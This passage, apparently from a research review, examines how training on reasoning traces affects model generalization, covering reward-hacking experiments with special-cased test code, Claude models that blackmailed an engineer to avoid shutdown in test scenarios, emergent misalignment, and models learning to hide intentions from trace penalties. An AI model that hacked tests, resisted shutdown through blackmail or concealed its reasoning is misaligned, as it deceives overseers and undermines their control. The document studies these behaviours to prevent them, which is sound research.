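Another possibility is that the data still contained a few hacks. An author responded to this objection that the judge had missed two or three special-cased programs, which the researchers found by hand and removed. Three examples would be about 2% of the dataset. That is not negligible, since 2% contrary examples was enough to reverse much of what the models had learned in Baines and colleagues' ship experiments.

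The best evidence against this objection comes from a multiple-choice version of the task, where the researchers first saw the effect. The model reasoned about the exercise and then chose between two programs, only one of which was special-cased. The researchers could tell which choice was the hack without a judge, so a missed hack can't explain that result.

#### Which exercises remained

A subtler objection is that the filter may mostly remove exercises where hacking is easy. The remaining examples might then reward the most hack-like behaviour possible on exercises where special-casing is awkward, which may be just talking about special-casing.

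Sampling ten attempts per exercise limits this problem. If the model hacks an exercise half the time, the chance that all ten attempts are hacks is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. At a hack rate of 80% the chance is 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. So the filter mostly drops exercises that the model hacks nearly every time.

The commenter who raised this objection predicted, with 80% confidence, that removing traces that state an intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect in the other base models. An author expected that halving the share of traces that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the others. These are forecasts rather than results, but the commenter and the author agreed that the traces were important.

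#### The change of prompt

Some commenters found the result unsurprising because developers already use a similar method on purpose. In context distillation, developers generate responses with a helpful prompt, then train the model on those responses with the prompt removed. The model learns to behave as if the prompt were still there. On this view, GPT-4o-mini had absorbed the instruction to pass the tests.

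Others replied that the researchers had removed every example in which the instruction succeeded. Context distillation normally keeps the behaviour the prompt was meant to produce, but here the model had to learn the instruction from responses that, in the end, didn't follow it.

The change of prompt and the reinforcement of hack-related reasoning are compatible explanations. Removing the instruction from the prompt makes the traces unusual for their context, and the instruction may influence the model through those traces. Some of that influence could also come through the honest programs, for instance in which edge cases they handle. Measuring how much the traces and the programs each contribute requires a control that changes or removes the traces.

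Later work changes the prompt in the opposite direction. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes generating responses with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training on those responses paired with prompts that permit it. This kept models from learning to special-case code, overwrite evaluation functions and flatter users, even when the training signal mistakenly rewarded such behaviour. The paper distinguishes the method from context distillation, which only removes instructions, whereas recontextualization can add or replace them. The results support the idea that models learn from the mismatch between a response and its prompt, but don't show whether they learn it from the traces or the answers.

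The change of prompt also affects how to describe the test. According to the post, the training and test exercises come from the same distribution, which rules out the usual explanation that a model misbehaves because the test is unfamiliar. But a commenter pointed out that the researchers removed hacks from the training responses and not from the evaluation responses. The model therefore trains on a different mix of responses than it would produce itself, even though the exercises match.

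### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Turner sees the result as support for a view he has held since 2022, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. On this view, how a model generalizes depends on why it acted as well as on what it did. A comment headed *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action* distinguishes the claim that the reasoning a model writes before its answer affects how it generalizes from the claim that "why a model produces its output tokens affects how it will generalise".

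A model can reach an honest answer through suspicious reasoning because different motives can produce the same text. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could pass the tests by hardcoding the results but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Its program is honest, but its motive isn't what the developers wanted. If it kept that motive out of its reasoning trace, its whole output could be identical to that of a model that never considered cheating.

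The first claim implies that training on either model's output should have the same effect, since the text is the same. Under the second claim, the effect could differ, because training might strengthen fear of the grader in one model and ordinary problem-solving in the other. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) calls these "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside a model that influence its actions and can gain or lose influence through selection.

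The commenter is more certain of the first claim. Training on text that includes a line of reasoning clearly makes the model more likely to write that reasoning. But training changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes the text more likely, which may not strengthen the computation that originally produced the text.

The experiment is a good example of this. GPT-4o-mini wrote about passing the tests at least partly because its system prompt told it to. Without that prompt, the model can't produce the same text by obeying it, so training has to strengthen something else, perhaps a general interest in passing tests. GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models had not written the text, so they had no original computation to strengthen. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about written reasoning.

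Inoculation prompting, discussed in *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), changes the prompt to try to control which motive training strengthens. It aims to make a model attribute reward hacking to following instructions rather than to wanting reward. Puria warns that researchers can't yet tell in advance whether this works. The method might still strengthen the desire for reward and merely tie it to certain environments.

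### Reasoning habits in reinforcement learning

Azarbal and colleagues worry any training that makes a model reason more about hacking could make it hack more, however well the grader detects hacks. They don't think their mechanism explains why current frontier models hack, and they tested it only on this coding task and its multiple-choice version. One commenter asked what kind of training would increase such reasoning without rewarding hacks.

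Ordinary reinforcement learning with an accurate grader would often do the reverse. The model usually trains on its responses with the prompt that produced them. If test-minded reasoning leads to hacks more often than other reasoning, and the grader rejects every hack, test-minded reasoning receives less reward and becomes rarer. For the same reason, the filter in the example above lowered the share of test-minded reasoning from 50% to 35%.

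Reasoning that doesn't affect the score is different. Suppose a model writes a test-minded trace with honest code 40% of the time, a plain trace with honest code 10% of the time, and a failed program the other 50%. The grader gives 1 to both kinds of honest code and 0 to failure, so the average reward is 0.5. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each option has a score that determines its probability, and one average update changes that score by

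probability × (reward − average reward).

The test-minded option gains 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the plain one 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With a step size of 1, the test-minded option's probability rises from 40% to about 50%, and the plain option's from 10% to only about 11%. The grader didn't check the traces, and both kinds of honest code earned the same reward, so the test-minded option gained more only because it was more common at the start.

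Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how a model's properties before reinforcement learning influence the result, and it includes this kind of "rich-get-richer" effect. If real training works similarly, a round of supervised fine-tuning on suspicious traces could still affect the model long afterwards, even if the grader is accurate from then on.

A habit could also spread because it earns reward in other tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects for reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In that model, more diverse training is more likely to favour reasoning about reward, even if it is rare at first. An intuitive explanation is that working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task, whereas a trick for sorting lists helps only on sorting tasks. A language model might then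 reason about graders even in coding tasks where doing so earns no extra reward.

Evidence from large training runs is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier work showing that reasoning about the grader increased while OpenAI trained its o3 model for capabilities. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach four checkpoints from that run that their grader favored one thing and some other authority favored another. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

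Even the o3 result doesn't show that suspicious reasoning spreads when all the rewarded answers are honest. If the grader sometimes rewarded hacks, reasoning about the grader may have spread because it helped the model earn reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. To explain why test-focused reasoning becomes more common before honest code, we would first need to know whether such reasoning raises reward on other tasks, was common from the start, or tends to occur with another trait that raises reward.

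The closest practical parallel to the experiment may be training a student model on a teacher model's reasoning traces that developers kept because the final answers were correct. If the teacher wrote those traces under pressure to pass tests, the student is trained on the resulting reasoning without the pressure that explains it, as the recontextualized models were. Checking the answers more carefully wouldn't reveal this, so developers would have to examine the traces too.

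Filtering the traces once, before fine-tuning, is fairly straightforward. Penalizing suspicious reasoning throughout reinforcement learning is riskier, because a model may learn to hide its intentions rather than abandon them. In the comments, one author acknowledges that the results seem to favour such penalties but calls them "the forbidden technique".

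## Alignment training with and without stated reasons

Training on suspicious reasoning may make a model less honest even when all the code in its training data is honest. If so, training on good reasons for good conduct might improve a model's behaviour more than training on the conduct alone. Anthropic looked into this after finding that its Claude models, acting as agents in fictional company scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour away.

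### Declining with more or less explanation

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in scenarios that gave it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before further training, the model took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over these three kinds of scenario.

The researchers first generated scenarios much like the tests and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option. The rate of unethical choices only fell to 15%.

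The researchers then sampled new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, and removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, admits uncertainty, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. The researchers again kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined. These responses contained more reasoning about ethics, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the gap.

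This procedure is similar to Azarbal and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment, except that the removed prompt asked for ethical reflection instead of hacks. Here too, the removed prompt could influence the model through anything in the response, not only the reasons. The prompt used in training also matters. Kutasov and colleagues note that putting a ruthless system prompt in front of well-behaved responses during training reduced misalignment more, even though the responses were unchanged.

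One important limit of this result is that extended thinking was off in all of these datasets, so the "reasoning" was an explanation in the visible response, not a private trace. The explanation can still come before the action, as a trace does, but the experiment doesn't show what training on hidden reasoning would do.

The other limit is that the researchers held the conduct fixed but let the wording vary. In a sample response generated without extra instructions, an AI that inspects damaged boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity, so this group's training data also included some moral reasons. In a sample generated with the best instructions, an AI refuses to falsify performance data and reasons through its duties to be transparent and follow rules. It then plans to document the problem, object to the unfair way its owners are judging it, and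 use the proper channels. Responses like these can differ in tone, in thoroughness and in what the assistant does after declining. The drop from 15% to 3% is strong evidence that better responses help, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from the reasons.

The trained model may also need to write out its reasons at test time. In one blackmail scenario, a model without the new training calls blackmail "an ethical gray area", then decides that its goal is more important. After training on another of the team's datasets, the model lists five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepts the shutdown. Testing both models without letting them deliberate first would show how much of the improvement depends on deliberation.

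### Advice on someone else's dilemma

That other dataset, "difficult advice", looks much less like the tests. The user faces the ethical problem, and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, the user designs cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any automated defence that would affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to pick a number because it lacks knowledge of the grid and the decision belongs to the people responsible for it. It suggests automating only small, reversible measures and finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers.

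To write these conversations, Claude drafted a scenario, rewrote the user's message to make it more realistic, and wrote a response under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and revised the response to fit that part better.

| Training data | Millions of tokens | Unethical option taken (%) |
|---|---|---|
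| No further training | | 22 |
| Assistant declines, ordinary responses | 30 | 15 |
| Assistant declines, more ethical reasoning | 30 | about 3 |
| Assistant declines, more ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 | about 1 |
| Difficult advice | 3 | about 1 |
| Difficult advice without the rewrite of the user's message | | 2 |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite of the response | | 19 |

The model trained on difficult advice did as well on the tests as the one trained on 28 times as much data that closely resembled them, and it did better on a broader, automated assessment of misbehaviour. It can't have done this by copying a refusal to blackmail, because the assistant was never the one facing the temptation in the training conversations.

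Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, barely below where the model started, so the choice of topics can't be the main cause. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the rewrite could have changed the advice as well as the explanation. The unrewritten responses also presumably contained some ethical reasoning, since the model that wrote them was instructed to follow the constitution. Whatever the rewrite added seems to have mattered far more than simply including reasons.

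In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) built a smaller version of the experiment in which they could control the reason exactly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on math problems whose solutions put the final answer in a box, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts. They counted a response as a success if the model boxed its answer there too.

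Trained on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of answers outside mathematics. When every training response began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5%. The rate was 97.4% when the loss excluded the boxed answer, so the model didn't need direct training on the box. The examples fit both "always box" and "box in mathematics", but the sentence states a general policy. The explanations given to Lampinen and colleagues' agents similarly specified which feature to follow.

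But a neutral sentence, which only described the question as one of a larger set, raised the rate to 62.5%. That is more than half of the improvement, and without this control the whole gain would have looked like an effect of the reason. Other filler sentences led to rates of 21.5% and up. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Perhaps the model learned to open every response with the same sentence and then continue in the style of its training data.

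They also trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice that touches on animal welfare. Each response had one version with moral reasons and another with the same practical recommendation but ordinary practical reasons. The models trained on moral reasons expressed more concern for animals when answering new questions. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the outcome measure scored expressed concern, which the moral reasons contain. In a similar experiment on self-preservation, the version without the model's personal stake still included arguments for keeping the model running. As the researchers point out, neither experiment compared responses with reasons to responses without them.

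*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) compares training on bare refusals, such as "I'm sorry", with training on safety reasoning that follows written guidelines. Training on bare refusals generalized poorly to new kinds of attack, and training on the reasoning did significantly better. The refusal-trained models often had the knowledge to respond safely, since their results improved when a selection step kept the best of several attempts. Written reasoning at test time may therefore have helped models use what they already knew, without teaching them any new value.

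### Wrong answers with innocent explanations

Researchers can also test the effect of stated reasons by training models on bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour tends to behave badly in many unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Later, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

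"Emergent Misalignment" also reports results for models trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. These models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard test questions. Since only the request differed, an innocent explanation in the prompt was enough to change what the models learned from the code.

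The protection was incomplete, however. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested such models in *Conditional misalignment*, using questions with similar classroom wording. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o hardly did. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. A stated reason can therefore limit bad behaviour to contexts that resemble the training data without removing it.

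Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether an explanation in the reasoning trace has a similar effect. They had Qwen3-32B think before answering, with a system prompt asking for deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, as if playing a game, and truthful help with everything else. They kept 6,000 questions with confident wrong answers and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on them, with the system prompt left in. They trained one set of models on the full traces and answers, and another on the same answers with an empty thinking block.

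The models answered eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with the same system prompt and with thinking off. These aren't trivia questions, so a model that had learned only the game would answer them normally. Models trained with the traces stripped out gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for those trained on full traces. Training on an earlier dataset, made without any reasoning, had led to a rate of 18.4%.

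The comparison between 6.3% and 3.1% is the fair one, because both groups trained on the same questions and final answers. In this fixed-answer experiment, the traces halved the rate of misalignment. Thinking was off at test time, so the difference probably came directly from the trained weights. The researchers suggest that the traces gave innocent reasons for the wrong answers, such as the user wanting an incorrect one. Each rate comes from about 2,400 answers, before exclusions for incoherence, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But each dataset had only three training runs, and three percentage points is a small difference if runs vary much.

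Answers written by a thinking model may keep some benefit of the thinking even after someone deletes it, which would help explain the drop from 18.4% to 6.3%. A model that has just reasoned about playing a game may phrase its wrong answer differently from one that answers at once, and that phrasing remains after the trace is deleted. But the datasets also differed in two other ways, either of which might account for the drop. Answers in the 18.4% dataset could have at most eight words, while those in the other two had to have at least 20. The datasets also differed in whether the answers came with an empty thinking block.

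Another result makes the first gap still harder to interpret. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on its own short answers, written without reasoning, its misalignment rate was only 2.1%, even lower than with Qwen's full traces. Dubiński and colleagues also sorted wrong answers from five models by how likely DeepSeek was to have written them. Misalignment was 0.2% after training on the most likely answers and 8.7% after training on the fourth most likely. How likely the student model is to write an answer can therefore matter as much as whether the answer comes with a trace.

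Experiments that create a no-trace control by deleting traces correctly hold the answers fixed, but those answers may already reflect the deleted reasoning. In that case, the experiment measures what the trace adds to the answer as written and does not capture any effect the reasoning had by changing the answer.

The effect of the traces also did not appear in a second model, Qwen3-32B. The paper's main text describes the Qwen result as a weaker version of the same effect, but its appendix figures show no reduction. The rate was 17.0% with traces from DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 15% to 16% for models trained on short answers without reasoning. This comparison has the same mismatch in answer length, so it doesn't show what Qwen's rate would have been with the traces stripped out, and the clean result so far comes from only one model.

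### Careless reasoning with correct answers

Training can affect safety even when neither the questions nor the answers involve ethics. Ren and colleagues found that models complied with more harmful requests after training on long mathematical traces. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in several smaller models in *When Thinking Backfires*. After they fine-tuned eight open models on GSM8K, the rate of harmful responses rose by about 5 percentage points on average.

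They also tried the same word problems with questions that need no reasoning. For example, one question asked what Natalia sold instead of how many clips she sold in April and May. Training on these questions did not change the average rate. Reading and writing about word problems therefore wasn't enough to make the models less safe, but this control changes the questions and answers as well as the reasoning.

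Another experiment by Yan and colleagues comes much closer to holding the answers fixed. They had GPT-4o-mini edit longer traces for GSM8K problems, adding habits such as vague justification, overconfidence and reliance on shortcuts for one group of models and removing such habits for the other. In both cases, they told it to keep the final answer exactly as it was, although it may not always have done so.

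| Models | Change after careless traces | Change after clean traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +22.2 | −5.7 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +21.3 | −6.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +7.7 | +0.3 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +21.1 | −2.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | +5.7 | −0.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +36.0 | +29.2 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | +4.6 | −0.7 |

(The figures are changes in the percentage of harmful responses.)

Careless traces did more harm than clean ones in seven of the eight models, and clean traces made five of them slightly safer. Long mathematical reasoning therefore doesn't have to weaken safety. But carelessness doesn't explain all of the harm, since Mixtral became much less safe even with clean traces.

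The two groups' traces had similar lengths. Yan and colleagues also split the data by sentence complexity, word length, formality and number of words, and retrained on each part. Training on careless traces still led to harmful responses 21 to 29 percentage points more often than training on clean ones, so simple differences in style don't explain the result.

But "careless" may be too mild a description. The editing prompt specified a "misbehavior style", and the examples came from a list that included fabrication and gaming an evaluation. A model trained on the edited traces could have learned to skip checks, possibly including whether a request is harmful. It could also have learned to write like someone who doesn't mind cutting corners. Under either explanation, we would expect more harmful responses after training on correct arithmetic.

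Yan and colleagues propose another mechanism, in which mathematics and safety compete for the same parts of the network. They identified neurons that were especially active when a model refused harmful requests. Switching these off raised the rate of harmful responses by 13.3 points and cut mathematical accuracy by 18.2 points, whereas switching off random neurons had smaller effects on accuracy and didn't increase harmful responses. Training on careless traces also changed the network's activity more than training on clean ones did. If this is the main cause, the careless traces overwrote more of the models' earlier safety training rather than teaching them a bad attitude.

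*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the same possibility for emergent misalignment. A safety-trained model may forget some of its safety training when it learns from very different data, and earlier work found that even harmless fine-tuning data can have this effect. Forgetting could explain why a model stops refusing harmful requests, but it less naturally explains why a model would volunteer the idea of robbing a bank.

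### Content, quality or character

Training a model on stated reasons could improve its behaviour because of the content of the reasons, because responses that include reasons tend to be better, or because the reasons are evidence of what kind of character is speaking.

The stripped-trace experiment is the best evidence that the content of the trace matters, because it kept the answers the same and replaced the trace with an empty thinking block. But it didn't include irrelevant traces of the same length, and the boxing experiment shows that even an irrelevant sentence can have a large effect. In that experiment, the stated policy had an effect 32 points larger than the best neutral sentence, so content did matter, though the behaviour was trivial.

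The quality of the responses seems to matter too. De la Fuente and Conmy had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-4B rewrite the same initial responses to bring out the same reasons. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites led to stronger concern for animals and stronger self-preservation than training on Qwen3.5-4B's, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on science questions more. The final rewrite in the difficult-advice data also suggests that quality matters. But not every measure of quality works. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected transcripts by the score of the model Anthropic used to judge responses in training than when they only removed transcripts in which the assistant misbehaved.

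The character explanation has the most direct support from models' internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad advice. They found several patterns associated with misaligned characters, including one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Reasoning models rewarded for bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning traces, even though their training had supplied only a score and no examples of bad reasoning to imitate.

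Kutasov and colleagues also found signs of this in Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. Because the stories also narrate the characters' reasons, this result doesn't separate the effect of the characters from the effect of their reasons. The researchers say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

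Rewarding good conduct can also have broad effects without anyone writing out the reasons for it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour. The resulting model did better than one trained only on the standard data in 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and reward hacking. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points. This is evidence against the view that a model must learn from stated reasons to generalize well. However, the researchers' full list of target traits included honesty and openness about uncertainty, so some of the reward may have gone to good explanations.

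In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the character explanation. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. After training, closer prompts drew more evil responses. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no general direction of misalignment that transferred between models. On this account, a fine-tuned model extends what it learned to similar prompts more than it adopts a new character.

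Distance between the training data and the test scenario probably explains part of the pattern. It fits the misalignment that appears only with classroom wording, but it fits the difficult-advice result less well. Conversations with a worried user look much less like an agent's blackmail scenario than transcripts of other agents facing temptation do, yet training on the conversations was far more effective per token. The conversations might still be close to the blackmail scenario in the model's internal representation, which can group texts by moral theme rather than format.

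The best single explanation for these results seems to be that the model learns a character from its training data, and that stated reasons are unusually strong evidence of what that character is. An assistant might not blackmail someone because it thinks blackmail is wrong, because blackmail would probably fail, or because the idea never came up. Its behavior is consistent with all three, just as the cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining* were consistent with more than one set of values. This would explain why 10,000 examples of good conduct without stated reasons had so little effect, why innocent reasons reduced the harm from wrong answers, and why careless reasoning did harm even when the answers were right.

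A sharper test would train two copies of a model on equally well-written responses with the same refusals, changing only the kind of reason given. One copy would learn that blackmail betrays the victim, and the other that it tends to backfire. Both would then face scenarios in which blackmail was certain to succeed. If only the quality of the responses mattered, the copies should refuse equally often. If the second copy blackmailed more, the kind of reason must have mattered. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the reason itself from the effect of the character it conveys, because giving a moral reason is one of the main ways to show a moral character.

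## What a fixed-answer experiment can and cannot establish

Suppose researchers ran the blackmail experiment, and the copy trained on "blackmail tends to backfire" blackmailed more people than the copy trained on "blackmail betrays the victim". If the difference is larger than chance would produce between two runs on the same data, the traces caused it, because the copies started from the same weights and nothing else in their training data differed. Researchers can conclude this without knowing how the traces had their effect.

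But this conclusion applies only to each set of text as a whole. The moral reasons might also have been longer, more familiar to the model or a better fit with a flat refusal, and any of these could have caused the difference.

### Telling an effect from chance

Two training runs on the same data give different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines things like the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than any difference the researchers had measured between datasets or training methods. Reducing the uncertainty from the seed takes more training runs, because more test questions reduce only the error from the choice of questions.

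The standard formula for the number of runs per group is

n ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. With this many runs, an experiment has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the Greek models σ was 4.4 points, so a difference of 10 points takes about five runs per group, one of 6.3 points takes 11, and one of 3.2 points takes 40. Even these numbers are rough. Three runs are so few that the 95% interval for σ itself stretched from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

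Some outcomes are noisier than others. In the same three runs, the typical trace length stayed between 132 and 152 words, while the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Noise can be especially large out of distribution. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier work in which models all scored above 99% in distribution but ranged from nearly 0% to over 90% on one out-of-distribution test. A pilot study should therefore estimate σ separately for each outcome.

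The result can also depend on when training stops. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 coding examples. Both copies were trained on the same answers, written by OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, but on reasoning traces from different systems. At the end of training, the first copy solved 59.2% of the problems in a programming test and the second solved 3.7%. At the first checkpoint, the first had solved only 0.6% and the second 7.9%. Each copy was trained only once, and the paper promotes a service that supplies the kind of trace that won. The final gap is too large to dismiss as ordinary noise, but researchers should choose the checkpoint in advance, because choosing it afterwards would let them report either kind of trace as better.

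### Length and the share of the loss

A longer trace adds passes through the network and takes up more of the training loss. *DICE* (2025) describes a mathematics dataset with about 135 reasoning tokens for every answer token. If the loss is an average over all tokens, a 10-token program accounts for 9% of the tokens after a 100-token trace but only 3% after a 300-token trace. The two groups then train on the same answers, but the loss gives those answers different weight.

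Researchers can correct for this by averaging the loss over each part separately. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, use

loss = (1 − λ) × (average loss on the trace) + λ × (average loss on the answer)

with λ = 0.5, so each part gets half the weight at any length. They use this formula to train a small model to match a larger model's predictions, but it works equally well for ordinary fine-tuning.

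This precaution matters because where the loss is applied can change the results. In one test, *Post-Reasoning* trained models on identical data, in which the answer came before the justification, with identical seeds. It varied only whether the answer contributed to the loss. Excluding the answer from the loss raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. In many studies, differences of that size would look like an effect of the traces.

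Reweighting doesn't equalize the number of tokens the model writes at test time. That requires training traces of similar length. Asking a model to write more isn't a good way to get them because, as *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out, prompts that change the length of reasoning also change which reasoning the model produces. A better method is to write several versions of every trace and choose pairs of similar length.

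Researchers can then measure the effect of the extra tokens alone by adding a group trained with filler of the same length as the traces. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that replacing the content of its traces with dots made generalization much worse, so the longer context could not explain why the traces helped.

### How familiar the trace already is

A trace may teach a model more because the model already writes in a similar way. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal et al., 2025) compared human-written solutions to mathematics problems with solutions from a larger Gemma model. Before training, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's correct ones, so the human text was less familiar. Training on the human solutions led to lower accuracy (17%) than training on the larger model's correct solutions (23%).

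To test whether familiarity was the cause, the researchers had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% in the small model and from 30% to 37% in a 9-billion-parameter one. But the paraphrases were only slightly more familiar, with perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a model) falling from 3.996 to 3.873. The paraphrases may also have been clearer, which would improve accuracy for a reason other than familiarity.

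Familiarity isn't enough to make a solution good training data. When Chandra and colleagues trained the small model on completely flawed solutions with wrong answers, the starting loss was only 0.59, yet accuracy fell to 8%. The DeepSeek traces were also easier to fit than the gpt-oss traces but led to worse generalization, which is further evidence against treating low loss as a measure of quality.

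A fixed-answer experiment can control for familiarity by having one model paraphrase both sets of traces, then pairing traces to which the starting model assigns similar probabilities. But some of the difference in probability may come from the meaning of the traces. A plan to cheat is unusual in a programming exercise, so matching may leave only the vaguest plans. Researchers should report results with and without matching, because a difference that disappears after matching could have come from either the unfamiliar wording or the more explicit plans that matching removed.

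### Who wrote the trace

Models trained on another model's traces also pick up its style. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that student models reproduced their own teacher's sentence patterns, even after the researchers removed formatting markers from the comparison.

A small stylistic feature can greatly affect accuracy. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), inserting the word "Okay" near the start of a response raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 38% to about 70%. If the traces with sound reasoning in an experiment usually began with "Okay" and the unsound ones didn't, the difference in accuracy might have nothing to do with soundness.

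The simplest control is to have the same model write both sets of traces. This doesn't fully solve the problem if the writer gets different instructions for each set, because the instructions might leave hidden marks of the kind subliminal learning depends on. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) addresses a similar problem in studying such marks. Some of its teacher models learn from templated sentences to prefer a particular animal, such as the raven. Some control teachers get ordinary answers instead of these sentences, and others get the same templates with random animals. A trace experiment could likewise include traces from a writer given irrelevant instructions of the same length. Repeating the experiment with another writer, and with a student from a different model family, would test whether the effect depends on a particular pair of models.

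### Whether the trace leads to the answer

Editing a sound trace into a bad one while keeping the answer may produce a trace that no longer leads to that answer. The model could then learn to ignore its reasoning, as apparently happened when Misra and colleagues paired right traces with wrong answers. Any difference between the groups might come from this mismatch rather than from the bad reasoning.

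A separate model can measure the mismatch by predicting the answer from the question and the trace. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) uses such a check for traces meant to imitate students' mistakes. The checker is a small Llama model trained to continue flawed reasoning without correcting it, since a correction would make it mispredict the student's answer. Its answer matched the student's 70.2% of the time, so it is useful for comparing sets of traces but not for confirming that a single trace leads to its answer. In a fixed-answer experiment, both sets of traces should lead to the given answer equally often.

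### Answers that depend on the reasoning

Filtering traces can change which questions and answers are in a dataset, even when nobody edits them. In *Hint Tuning*, keeping only traces with correct answers reduced a set of 1,000 to 421, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. If researchers filter two sets of traces separately, they can end up with hard problems in one and easy problems in the other. They can avoid this by dropping a question from every set when any set lacks an acceptable trace for it.

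The answers should be identical character for character, including comments and variable names in a program. Even identical answers may reflect the reasoning that first produced them, as may have happened with the wrong trivia answers that Dubiński and colleagues copied into their no-trace data. Using answers from a neutral source, such as programs written by people who saw neither set of traces, avoids giving one group answers that better suit its reasoning.

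But then someone has to write the traces to fit answers that already exist, which makes them justifications after the fact. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by training on reasoning that the model wrote before it had any supervision, and keeping only the reasoning that led to the correct decision. This works for a decision about whether to intervene because many different traces can end in the same word, whereas two natural attempts at a long program will rarely end in identical code. Natural reasoning is therefore easiest to study in a fixed-answer experiment when the answers are short.

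### What "independently of the final answer" means

This example uses four copies of a model trained on programming exercises. A bad trace is reasoning aimed at getting past the tests, and a bad answer is a program that special-cases them. The numbers below are invented hack rates on new exercises.

| Answers in training | Sound traces | Bad traces | Effect of bad traces |
|---|---|---|---|
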